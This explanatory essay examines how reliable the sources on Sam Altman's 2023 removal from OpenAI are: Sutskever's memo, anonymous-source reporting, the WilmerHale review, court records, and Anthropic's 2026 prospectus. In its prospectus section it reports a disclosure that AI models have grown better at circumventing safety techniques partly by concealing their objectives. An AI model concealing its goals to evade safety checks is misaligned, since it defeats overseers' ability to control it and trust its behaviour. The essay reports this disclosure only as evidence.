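In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever sent a 52-page memo about Altman to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. It begins by alleging that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", and journalists and lawyers have since treated it as the central document in the case against him.

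According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had already been telling the directors about these matters when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Most of those he used, or perhaps all, came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, then went through the memo with him item by item and asked how he knew each thing:

| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | Someone else placed to know |
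|---|---|---|
| Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap | Lightcap |
| Brockman was "essentially fired" from his earlier employer, Stripe | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman misreported the legal team's view of a safety review | Murati and her screenshots | Jason Kwon, who oversaw the legal team |
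| Altman set Daniela Amodei and Murati against each other | Murati | Daniela Amodei |
| Altman retaliated after Murati gave him critical feedback | Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, the head of HR, who sat in on their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever's own experience | Pachocki |

Sutskever had not spoken to Lightcap, Brockman, Kwon or Yoon about any of this. When Eddy asked why not, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", though he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

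A claim becomes weaker evidence each time someone retells it. Suppose Lightcap's statement about Y Combinator would have a likelihood ratio of 10, because he would make it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.09 if it were false. Suppose also that anyone who passes the story on gets it backwards one time in ten. Murati's version then has a ratio of about 4.8, and Sutskever's has about 3.2. These probabilities are invented, but errors in retelling would weaken the evidence at other rates too, and the directors were reading Sutskever's version, which had passed through two people after Lightcap. They could have asked Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator. He has said publicly that he and his colleagues did not want Altman to leave, only to choose between the two organisations, though some of Altman's former colleagues there have given reporters a harsher account.

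The shared informant matters even more for the memo's main point, which was about a pattern. Suppose a document lists ten incidents, each 80 percent likely to have happened as described. If ten unconnected people each reported one, the chance that fewer than half are right is under 1 percent. If one person reported all ten, and is either right about everything or wrong about everything, the chance that they are all wrong is 20 percent. Murati's reliability was not all-or-nothing, and the true figure for any such memo lies between these extremes. Readers should therefore consider how many people saw the incidents as well as how many incidents are listed.

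The memo is stronger evidence than this suggests because many of its items were screenshots of messages, which record what people wrote at the time and do not depend on Murati's memory. She could still choose which messages to pass on, though, and a genuine message can mislead without the ones around it. Murati had also made similar complaints long before anyone was planning to remove Altman. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, describes a list that Murati dated 30 September 2022 and apparently gave to Altman. In it she complained of constant changes of priority and asked him to bring his concerns to her so that she would not hear them from others. The list shows that her complaints about his management did not originate in hindsight. But it comes from the same witness, and a complaint about chaotic management is not an accusation of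 lying.

The directors also had evidence that did not come from Murati. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, summarises the main allegations in a detailed account of the firing that Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published in March 2025. One is that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had never said. Sutskever knew what Altman had told him and McCauley knew what she had said, so together they could establish the discrepancy. Another is that Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, and Toner found that it had approved only one. The directors' case therefore rested on at least two lines of evidence, and a researcher who learned that Murati supplied the screenshots would be wrong to discard all of it. Field reports Toner's testimony that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced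 the board's own, which implies that the board already had some.

Sutskever's failure to ask around also looks more understandable given his worries about Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear". Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon all worked for Altman, and he might have quickly learned of a question to any of them. But Sutskever didn't give this as his reason. The memo suggested that the directors might talk to other employees, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever never discussed this with the directors and didn't know whether anyone had followed up.

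Secrecy about Murati's role misled anyone outside the boardroom who tried to count sources. Hagey reported that the directors felt unable to disclose how much of their information had come from her. Murati, the chief technology officer, was also the first to sign the letter calling for Altman's return. An outsider listing witnesses that week would have put her on Altman's side and concluded that she did not believe the allegations, when she was their main source.

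### The Deployment Safety Board claim

The allegation about the safety review can be traced from person to person in more detail than anything else in the memo. The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, reviewed models before release. In 2023, OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of its best model. Altman allegedly told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need DSB review. Murati asked Kwon about this on Slack, and he replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

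Murati passed screenshots to Sutskever, who put them in the memo under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". His testimony two years later shows that he had little to add himself. He hadn't spoken to Kwon, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. "But back then, I thought I knew it." Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no.

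Other people's versions of the episode began to differ from Murati's:

| Account | What happened, on this version |
|---|---|
| Murati's deposition, played at the trial in May 2026 | Altman said the lawyers had exempted the model. Kwon said something different. Murati made sure that the model went through the DSB. |
| Mowshowitz, summarising Hagey's article | Altman said the lawyers had exempted the model, and the head lawyer denied it. Mowshowitz takes it that the model skipped the review. |
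| McCauley's deposition, as Business Insider reported it | Altman wrongly said the lawyers had told him that the model did not need review before its launch in India. |
| Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioning an expert witness | Altman released the model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. |

The launch in India probably comes from a different incident. Mowshowitz lists a complaint that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval and that Altman had not told the board. Either McCauley or the reporter may have merged the two incidents. Anyone who has learned of several lapses in safety review over a year could make this mistake in good faith, much as John Dean remembered Nixon's remarks from one meeting as part of another.

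Molo's version made the allegation much more serious, because releasing a model without review could have harmed the public, while a false statement that a colleague caught in time could not. He was asking law professor David Schizer for an opinion on assumed facts, and Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, noted that Schizer's answers depended on Molo proving those facts. Schizer replied that no board could accept such conduct. His reply is evidence of what nonprofit boards usually tolerate, but it adds no evidence about GPT-4 Turbo. A reader who saw only a headline about a governance expert condemning Altman could easily count Schizer as another witness.

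Murati's sworn account is better evidence than the memo because she took part in both conversations. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Kwon, found that his account differed from Altman's, and called this "misalignment" between the two men. By the time she testified, she was running a company that competes with OpenAI, which gives her an interest in Altman's reputation. But the memo's screenshots show that she was already making the same complaint in 2023, when she worked for him. That is the memo's main contribution to the DSB claim.

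Altman very probably did tell Murati that the lawyers had exempted the model, because she heard him and thought it odd enough to check at once. Kwon's reply is good evidence that he had not given that advice himself, but weaker evidence that nobody in his department had. Altman might have spoken to a more junior lawyer or taken a vague answer as permission. Murati could tell the court that the statement was untrue, but not whether Altman knew that when he made it, so whether he was "lying", the word in the memo's heading, is still open.

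The claim that GPT-4 Turbo was released without review is probably false. Murati, the executive in charge of the technology, said she had sent it to the DSB. This account makes her look careful, but it also weakened the case Musk's side was using her testimony to make, and the DSB's records would easily disprove it if it were untrue.

Kwon's account would help most. As far as Sutskever knew, nobody discussed asking Kwon before the directors voted. Asking him "Did you or anyone on your team tell Sam this?" might have shown whether the claim was a lie or a misunderstanding. Altman's messages to the legal team in the weeks before could show the same thing now.

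### How reporting from unnamed insiders works

Most of what the public knew about these events before the trial came from people journalists did not name. The reporter almost always knows who these people are, and often an editor does too, so "anonymous" is a slightly misleading word for them. The reporter and the insider agree on terms before they talk. If the insider speaks "on background", the reporter can use the information but describes the source vaguely, for example as "a person familiar with the matter". If the insider speaks "off the record", they usually expect the reporter not to publish the information, though the reporter may look for someone else to confirm it. Before publication, the reporter asks for documents, tries to find a second source, and asks the people concerned to respond to the allegations.

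Insiders at AI labs have ordinary reasons to want anonymity. OpenAI had made departing staff sign confidentiality agreements or risk losing their equity, so many former employees could not safely put their names to true accounts. Anonymity is therefore weak evidence that a source is hiding a bad motive. Its main drawback is that readers can't judge the source's interests or tell whether two articles rely on the same person.

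Karen Hao tells readers more about her sources in *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI. She reports drawing on more than 300 interviews with around 260 people, including more than 150 interviews with over 90 current or former OpenAI employees and executives. She required accounts from at least two people, or notes and documents from the time, for every scene. She asked most people who recalled a conversation to repeat the words several months later, to check whether their memories were stable. She also warns that she did not necessarily interview everyone she names or quotes.

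These are good precautions, so a researcher should trust Hao's book more than one without such a note. But the interview total is little evidence for any single claim. Only Altman, Murati and Kwon took part in the exchanges about the DSB, and perhaps a handful of others had read the messages or the memo. A reporter who interviewed 260 people could not have found more first-hand witnesses than that. Hao's account of the episode ends with Kwon having no idea how Altman had got that impression, which is close to the wording of Kwon's Slack reply, so Hao or one of her informants had probably seen the reply. If so, her account adds little to the message itself, although it is some reassurance that the message is genuine.

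The two-person rule has a similar limit. If Murati told Sutskever something and Sutskever told Toner, a reporter could get confirmation from two people who sincerely believed it, but the claim would still rest on Murati. Careful reporters ask each person how they know, but they seldom print the answer because it might identify the source. Asking for a quotation twice, months apart, catches people who are improvising but not someone who has told the story so often that they now remember the wrong version, as the experiment on slanted letters would predict.

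Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), also has a large source base, with more than 250 interviews, and the Journal article came from the same research. Altman cooperated with Hagey but not with Hao, and he later posted that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the books then coming out, Hagey's and one by Ashlee Vance. Hagey still published a long list of damaging allegations, so his cooperation doesn't mean she was on his side. Because Altman had the chance to answer the allegations, readers can learn more from what he specifically denied, and what he didn't, than they could have from silence. OpenAI's leaders chose not to give Hao their version, so her account of what they were thinking must come from other people or from documents.

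Readers can sometimes work out who might have talked. Sutskever testified that he had shown the finished memo to nobody at OpenAI before sending it, except possibly Murati. Hagey described its contents sixteen months after the firing, so her information must have originated with someone in a small group: Sutskever, Murati, the three directors, and the lawyers and investigators who later obtained copies. Mowshowitz, who said he had no inside knowledge, guessed from the article's content and timing that Murati was one of Hagey's sources. If he was right, the article and the memo share an informant, and a researcher should not count them as two confirmations of the DSB claim. The same is true if the source was instead a director who had read the memo.

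Mowshowitz also wrote that Hagey's article had confirmed the account he pieced together in 2023, and that anonymous sources had since told him it was right on the central points. His account may well be correct, but he built it from leaks by people close to the board, who were also the people most likely to talk to Hagey and later to him. The agreement among his account, Hagey's article and the later sources would be stronger evidence if one of the three had come mainly from people who wanted Altman back.

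He then pasted the article into Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked whether the firing had been justified if the reporting was accurate. Claude answered that it appeared to have been. Researchers now do this routinely, and it can help them check their reasoning, but it couldn't verify the facts here because Claude was working from the same article. A commenter on the post said that such a question tends to get a yes whatever the article contains.

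### Two sentences put to Sutskever

Readers rarely learn whether a journalist's unnamed insiders described somebody correctly. In the October 2025 deposition, Eddy gave them a small chance to find out by reading sentences from Hagey's article to Sutskever and asking whether they were true. Sutskever had told Molo earlier that day that he wasn't familiar with the article. He also said he hadn't spoken to Hagey for it and didn't know who had.

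Sutskever confirmed Hagey's statement that he "had been waiting for a moment when the board dynamics would allow" Altman's replacement as chief executive. He meant a board whose majority was not "obviously friendly with Sam", which a run of departures had brought about. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible before the departures.

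Eddy then read him a passage about the employees' reaction to the firing: "Sutskever was astounded. He had expected the employees of OpenAI to cheer." Sutskever corrected it, saying he had expected indifference, not cheers. He didn't say whether he had been astounded.

Both of Hagey's sentences describe what Sutskever was thinking. Readers often assume that a reporter who writes this way has interviewed the person concerned, but somebody else had told Hagey what Sutskever was waiting for and what he expected. This source understood his strategy well and was right that he had misjudged the staff, but described a more dramatic misjudgement than he remembered. Stories often change this way as people pass them on, because "he thought they would cheer" is easier to remember than "he thought they wouldn't much mind".

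It is also possible that Hagey's informant was right and Sutskever wrong. He was testifying almost two years later, and it is more embarrassing to have expected applause than indifference. Both accounts are recollections, not records from the time. If Sutskever sent another director a message on 16 November 2023 about how the staff would take the news, it would be better evidence than either account.

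Even if Sutskever's answers are taken as the truth, two sentences are very weak evidence about the accuracy of the rest of the article. Suppose a researcher starts by treating every accuracy rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After one accurate and one inaccurate sentence, the 95 percent range for the article's rate runs from about 9 to about 91 percent. An article that was 90 percent accurate would produce one of each in 18 percent of such tests, and one that was 60 percent accurate would do so in 48 percent. The result is therefore more likely if the article is 60 percent accurate, but by a factor of less than 3.

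The passages weren't a fair sample either. Eddy, who represented OpenAI, chose them because the answers might help her client, and an admission that Sutskever had waited a year for his chance did help. Both passages concern motives and expectations, which are the hardest things for a reporter to learn accurately from other people. Hagey would probably have done better on dates, attendance and the wording of messages. The second passage is also hard to score, because it was right about the surprise but wrong about its size, and a generous marker could call it nearly correct.

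News outlets can also report the same named, on-the-record testimony differently. After Sutskever testified at the trial in May 2026, Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reported that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman for the board, while Bloomberg Government reported that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. His deposition fits Bloomberg's version much better. In it, he said that he had thought about removing Altman for a year and that he collected the screenshots after the directors asked for them. The difference matters for judging whether he was a worried colleague or had been building a case all along.

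A researcher would need to check about a hundred randomly chosen statements to estimate an article's accuracy to within about ten percentage points. This is now partly feasible for the OpenAI story, because the trial exhibits include the document of 16 November 2023 in which four directors agreed to dismiss Altman, as well as dozens of text messages from the following weekend. A researcher could list every checkable statement in Hagey's and Hao's accounts of those days, sort them into events, quotations and states of mind, and compare each with the exhibits. The scores for events and quotations would be informative, but the exhibits would often contain no evidence about states of mind, and most of the people who could supply it have been telling the story ever since.

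## What board statements, commissioned reviews and securities filings establish

OpenAI's directors published the company's first explanation of the firing on its website on 17 November 2023. Official documents like this one spare researchers the problem of unnamed informants, but the people writing them have lawsuits in mind, so researchers need to read them differently.

### Why official statements are short

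A board statement has several authors, and any of them can object to a sentence. The four directors who removed Altman had seen different things and had to agree on one text. Drafting this way tends to remove the examples and leave the general complaint.

Legal risk further shortens board statements. A board that calls its chief executive a liar may be sued for defamation. If the executive's contract promises a payout unless the company dismisses them for cause, any reason the board gives can become evidence in a dispute over that payout. Companies and the people who leave them often sign agreements not to criticise each other or reveal confidential matters, so a few sentences may be all that either side publishes for years.

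Wording that survives legal review is more reliable, because a lawyer has usually asked whether the company could defend it. Omissions are less informative, since a board may cut a true and well-documented incident just to protect the employee who reported it. Lawyers also like wording that is literally accurate but gives a reassuring impression that no one has vouched for. Researchers therefore have to separate the literal claims from what a casual reader would infer, and then look for obvious questions left unanswered.

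### "Not consistently candid"

OpenAI's directors gave their reasons for removing Altman in two sentences:

| Phrase | What the directors committed themselves to | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| "a deliberative review process by the board" | They discussed the matter before deciding | Whether anyone outside the board investigated, and whether Altman could reply |
| "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" | In their judgement, he had been less than candid with them, probably more than once | What he said or withheld, and whether he meant to mislead them |
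| "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" | This had affected their oversight of the company | Which decisions it affected |
| "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading" | They had lost confidence in him | Whether anything else contributed |

"Not consistently candid" can mean lying, withholding information or being careless with it. It also describes a pattern, so proving or disproving a single incident would do little to settle the charge.

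Boards usually thank a departing chief executive without criticizing him. The directors who removed Altman thanked him but also accused him, which exposed them to legal action and alarmed investors. Few boards would take those risks over a charge they did not believe, so the statement is strong evidence of what the four directors thought. It is much weaker evidence that they were right, since some of what they believed came from Sutskever's memo.

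Even the conventional parts of a board statement can be useful when other evidence supports or contradicts them. The directors probably meant it when they wrote that they anticipated "a seamless transition" to Murati, though the phrase would normally mean nothing. Sutskever later testified that he had expected the staff to be indifferent, and the lawyers who reviewed the firing also found that the directors had not foreseen the upheaval.

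### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers, the two new directors on the committee overseeing the review, interviewed "several leading law firms" before choosing WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Neither had taken part in the firing, so they had no vote to defend. But they had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and he had been chief executive again for nine days when they hired the lawyers, so a finding that he should have stayed fired would have been awkward for them.

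OpenAI announced the outcome of the review on 8 March 2024, three months after the lawyers were hired. The lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. These totals show that the review was substantial, but outsiders cannot tell from them how many of the documents concerned Altman's candour or whether the lawyers saw messages on personal phones. The committee wrote that "many" employees had cooperated, so an important one may not have.

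WilmerHale concluded that the November statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This finding counts against the idea that the directors had a hidden motive, but it leaves open whether Altman had misled them, because people can accurately report their reasons for a decision even if they were mistaken about the facts. The committee wrote that the lawyers had evaluated the issues brought to the old board, along with others they found themselves, but it did not publish their conclusions about any of them. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) also noted that OpenAI had not explained where the "loss of trust" came from.

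The lawyers also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without "a full inquiry" and without giving Altman a chance to address their concerns. The directors had called this "a deliberative review process". Both descriptions can be accurate if the directors deliberated among themselves without putting the complaints to him, but few readers of the original announcement would have pictured that.

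The lawyers also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. This list covers most of the parties that might have sued or investigated OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal had reported the previous week that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, was looking into whether OpenAI had misled its investors. The committee therefore had good reason to want this finding published.

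People with different interests had already said much the same about safety, though. Emmett Shear, whom the old board had picked as interim chief executive, wrote on 20 November 2023 that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. Brad Lightcap told staff in a memo the day after the firing that safety was not the reason and blamed a breakdown in communication. Shear presumably got his information from the directors, while Lightcap was one of Altman's executives, so their agreement makes the finding more credible. The finding is hard to reconcile with Altman's later explanation that the directors had fired him out of fear of advanced AI, though he could answer that such a fear is different from a concern about a product.

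### "Did not mandate removal"

WilmerHale found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means the board was free to dismiss him but not obliged to. Boards are hardly ever obliged to fire anyone, so the second finding rules out very little. It would be accurate whether Altman had never misled the directors or had misled them several times about matters the lawyers thought forgivable.

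The committee never published the standard WilmerHale used to decide whether Altman's conduct mandated removal. The firm may have been applying his contract, Delaware company law, OpenAI's policies or its professional judgement. The argument that WilmerHale can't have found any lies, because lying to a board would surely mandate removal, therefore depends on an unknown standard.

A better argument on the other side is that the committee never said WilmerHale had found Altman candid with the directors. OpenAI was trying to restore confidence in him, so the committee would have had every reason to publish such a finding, even in one sentence. Lawyers are cautious about clearing anyone completely, and the committee may have wanted to avoid humiliating the old board, but the omission still makes it somewhat less likely that the lawyers cleared him on candour.

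The Japan Times (2024) reported that Altman "was cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated being fired". This is close to the committee's summary, but most people will remember the word "cleared", which is not in the summary. Taylor also went beyond the summary when he spoke to reporters. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes him as saying the review concluded that the old board had "acted in good faith" and that trust had broken down with Brockman as well as Altman. Neither point is in the written summary. Taylor had heard the lawyers' conclusions, so he may have been reporting something the committee left out, but a spoken paraphrase by the client is a weaker source than the text the committee approved.

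### Whether there is a written report

According to the committee's summary, WilmerHale "briefed" the committee "several times on the progress and conclusions of the review". The summary does not use the word "report", but journalists in March 2024 generally assumed that a full report existed. OODA Loop reported that the lawyers had submitted one and that OpenAI had chosen not to publish it.

Before the review was finished, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* said a key question was whether the firm would write a report at all. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards favour investigations by law firms because attorney-client privilege protects what they uncover, and that publishing the findings is generally against a company's interests. An opponent may also later obtain a written report. In April 2026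 Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that the review had produced no written report. This account is second-hand but probably right, because it matches the committee's choice of verbs and ordinary legal practice.

If no longer written report exists, the published summary is the fullest account of the findings that most people will ever see, and the lawyers' client approved it. Nobody can check it against a longer text to see whether the committee softened or dropped any findings. The lawyers' interview notes and the 30,000 documents presumably still exist, but they would be more useful for a new investigation than for checking this one.

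### What Toner and McCauley said afterwards

Toner and McCauley wrote in a joint post on the day the summary came out that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". WilmerHale had therefore heard these accusations, but the committee published no finding on them.

In May 2024, former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley wrote in The Economist that senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". On the podcast The TED AI Show that month, Toner accused him of withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and sometimes "outright lying to the board". She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate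 information about the company's few formal safety processes.

The last example seems to conflict with the finding that safety had nothing to do with the decision, and Taylor treated it that way. In a statement to the podcast, he said he was disappointed that Toner was revisiting the matter and repeated that the review had found the decision was not based on safety concerns.

Taylor was answering a different question, however. Toner complained that the directors could not believe what Altman told them, and by her account he had misinformed them about safety processes, among other subjects. A board can lose trust in a chief executive who misinforms it about safety processes even if it does not think any product is dangerous. The November statement supports this reading, because in it the board complained that it could not do its job but did not criticize OpenAI's products.

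On a less charitable reading, the summary and the former directors contradict each other. OpenAI's board existed to make sure powerful AI benefited everyone, so being misled about safety checks was almost by definition a safety concern for its directors. If Altman's statements about those checks were among their reasons for removing him, it was misleading to write without qualification that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety.

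The reading that the two accounts answer different questions fits more of the evidence, including Shear's post, which came from the old board's side that same week. But the committee's wording encouraged the public to conclude that safety never came up, which is probably false. The former directors' emphasis may also have shifted. Their essay appeared less than two weeks after Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led the team working on the long-term safety of advanced AI, left OpenAI. Safety was bound to be more prominent in an account written then than in one written in November. The directors' messages to each other before the vote would show how prominent it was at the time.

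There was no dispute over the phrase "mandate removal". Toner and McCauley wrote that whether such behaviour should generally require a chief executive's removal was a discussion for another time, and that they stood by their decision. In 2026, former directors testifying under oath repeated their criticism of Altman's honesty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and was on the board that Taylor described, four months later, as unanimous in backing Altman. D'Angelo is best placed to say whether he had changed his mind about Altman's candour or had decided that the company was safer with Altman in charge.

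An SEC filing from March 2024 settles part of one example. It showed control of the startup fund passing from Altman to one of its partners, so he had certainly held it. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said that he had no financial interest in the fund. Whether the directors knew would have to be checked in the board's minutes. The committee also published no finding on conflicts of interest, although OpenAI announced a stronger policy on them the same day. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) was still asking Altman for a briefing on how the company identified such conflicts, and for documents going back to 2015.

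### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that offers shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, known as an S-1, which includes the prospectus that investors read. Unlike the WilmerHale summary, an S-1 is subject to Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Buyers can sue if the statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact (one that a reasonable investor would consider important) or omitted one needed to keep it from being misleading. They need not prove intent to deceive. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, are also liable unless they can show that they investigated properly.

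Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, the day its registration statement took effect, and offered 980 million of them for a total of about $81 billion. Section 11 caps damages at the offering price, so a serious misstatement could in principle cost roughly that total. The SEC does not vouch for the contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

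Legal liability does most to make securities filings accurate when they report figures. The first version of Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October, contained results only up to June, and some people accused the company of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that 26 days was too short to prepare the results to the required standard, and correctly predicted that the next amendment, which came a week later, would include them. He had also relayed Bloomberg's figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent. Anthropic filed revenue of $16,956 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*) and an adjusted margin of 15 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Bloomberg's revenue figure was close, but its margin was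 four percentage points lower, perhaps because the two used different definitions of "adjusted".

Readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from exact figures if they pick the wrong one. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and, by Mowshowitz's reading, a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. The net loss came mainly from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which became a larger liability as the company's value rose. "Anthropic lost $80 billion" is therefore accurate under accounting rules but doesn't describe how the business performed.

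The law also pushes companies to disclose risks, and Anthropic devoted about 94 pages to them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the listed risks include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also says its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives. Companies list remote risks freely because a warning protects them if those risks materialize, so the length of the list is poor evidence of how worried they are. The statement about the models is more useful because it describes something that has already happened and could mislead investors if it were false.

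Nolan called the risk disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Nolan was comparing the prospectus with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Readers can't tell from a warning that AI "could" pose such a risk whether he holds that estimate or one as low as 1 percent.

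The amendments also let researchers watch a claim change while the company was answerable for it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which the policy defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The threshold concerns a doubling in the pace at which capabilities improve. Over nine days in November 2026 the record developed like this:

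| Date | Source | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Amendment No. 1 | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and AI's help is much of the reason |
| 9 November | Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
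| 10 November | Amendment No. 2 | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two positions are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go. In 2021, in a case against Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that a warning about a possible event may mislead investors if the event has already happened. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had a reason to replace "may imminently meet" as soon as the company had made its determination. The new sentence is strong evidence that Anthropic made the determination, but weaker evidence that AI has doubled the pace of its research.

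The disclosure is also not a clear statement against interest. Meeting the threshold brings extra safety obligations, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as putting AI that improves AI at the core of the business plan, so telling investors that this is under way may please them as much as it worries them. METR's estimate is a useful check because METR published its findings itself, whereas WilmerHale reported to a committee that decided what to release. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in and supplied the data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

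A prospectus is also good evidence of formal power. Anthropic disclosed that a trust of financially disinterested trustees can elect a majority of its directors, and that its founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Researchers can verify such rights in the company's charter, but the charter doesn't show how anyone would behave in a crisis. OpenAI's directors, for example, had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but he returned within two weeks.

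Legal liability does least to ensure that statements about beliefs and motives are accurate. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue fact merely because it proves wrong, though a company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion or hides facts that undercut it. The founders' letter on Anthropic's offering website introduces its claims about AI's benefits with "We believe". A court could examine whether the founders held those beliefs, but it would rarely have reason to.

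The threat of lawsuits is also a weak check on the history a company tells investors. Around the time of the share sale, Singh's *Anthropic* retells the story that the seven founders held Claude back because they feared starting an AI race, and that OpenAI started one anyway by releasing ChatGPT first. The delay should be easy to confirm. The motive reflects well on the people selling the shares, and an investor who wanted to sue over it would have to prove what seven people feared in 2022 and that it mattered to the price. Founders who also worried that Claude was unfinished, or that they had too few chips to serve it, could honestly mention only the race. Their messages from that year would help to separate these reasons, but a company does not have to include old messages in a prospectus.

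## What court records prove and what they leave open

A lawsuit can force people to hand over old messages that a company would never publish. Musk's suit against OpenAI brought out emails from 2017, a co-founder's private journal and hours of sworn testimony, and anyone writing about the company's early years will draw on them. Journalists tend to call everything in a case file "court documents", but the file mixes accusations, arguments, evidence and decisions. An accusation quoted from it has no more authority than a press release.

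### The parts of a case file

The first six parts below run roughly from weakest to strongest as evidence of what somebody said or did. The last two are decisions, and their weight depends on what the judge or jury had to decide.

| Part | What it can prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading | What a party alleged, and when | Nobody has tested it |
| Brief | The best case a party's lawyers could make | Lawyers pass over what hurts their client |
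| Sworn declaration | What a witness will put in writing at the risk of perjury | A lawyer usually drafts it, and nobody cross-examines the witness on the spot |
| Deposition | How a witness answered hostile questions | Lawyers pick the subjects, and the public may see only extracts |
| Trial testimony | The same, with other witnesses and documents at hand to contradict it | Time is short and the witness has rehearsed |
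| Exhibit | What somebody wrote at the time | One side chose it |
| Judge's order | What the judge ruled, and which facts neither side disputed | The judge may have had to assume one side's version |
| Verdict | The jurors' answer to the question on the form | It has no bearing on questions they did not reach |

Musk's November 2024 complaint made 26 claims. On the Friday before jury selection, the judge granted his request to streamline the case, after which only two claims remained for trial (Fortune, 2026). The fraud claims may have been true, but they were not among the two that a jury would hear.

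Briefs sound more certain than the evidence warrants because the law requires it. When OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to rule without a trial, it asserted that there was "no genuine dispute of material fact" that Musk lacked standing, the right to bring the claim. Every motion of this kind contains some version of that phrase because it is the legal test. The judge rejected the argument three months later.

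Some declarations contain a witness's own story, while others only attach documents, which helps in tracing which side submitted what. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge's January ruling, cites one side's declaration for nearly every quotation. Musk's side submitted Brockman's private notes, and OpenAI's side submitted the evidence that people close to Musk had heard about OpenAI's plans.

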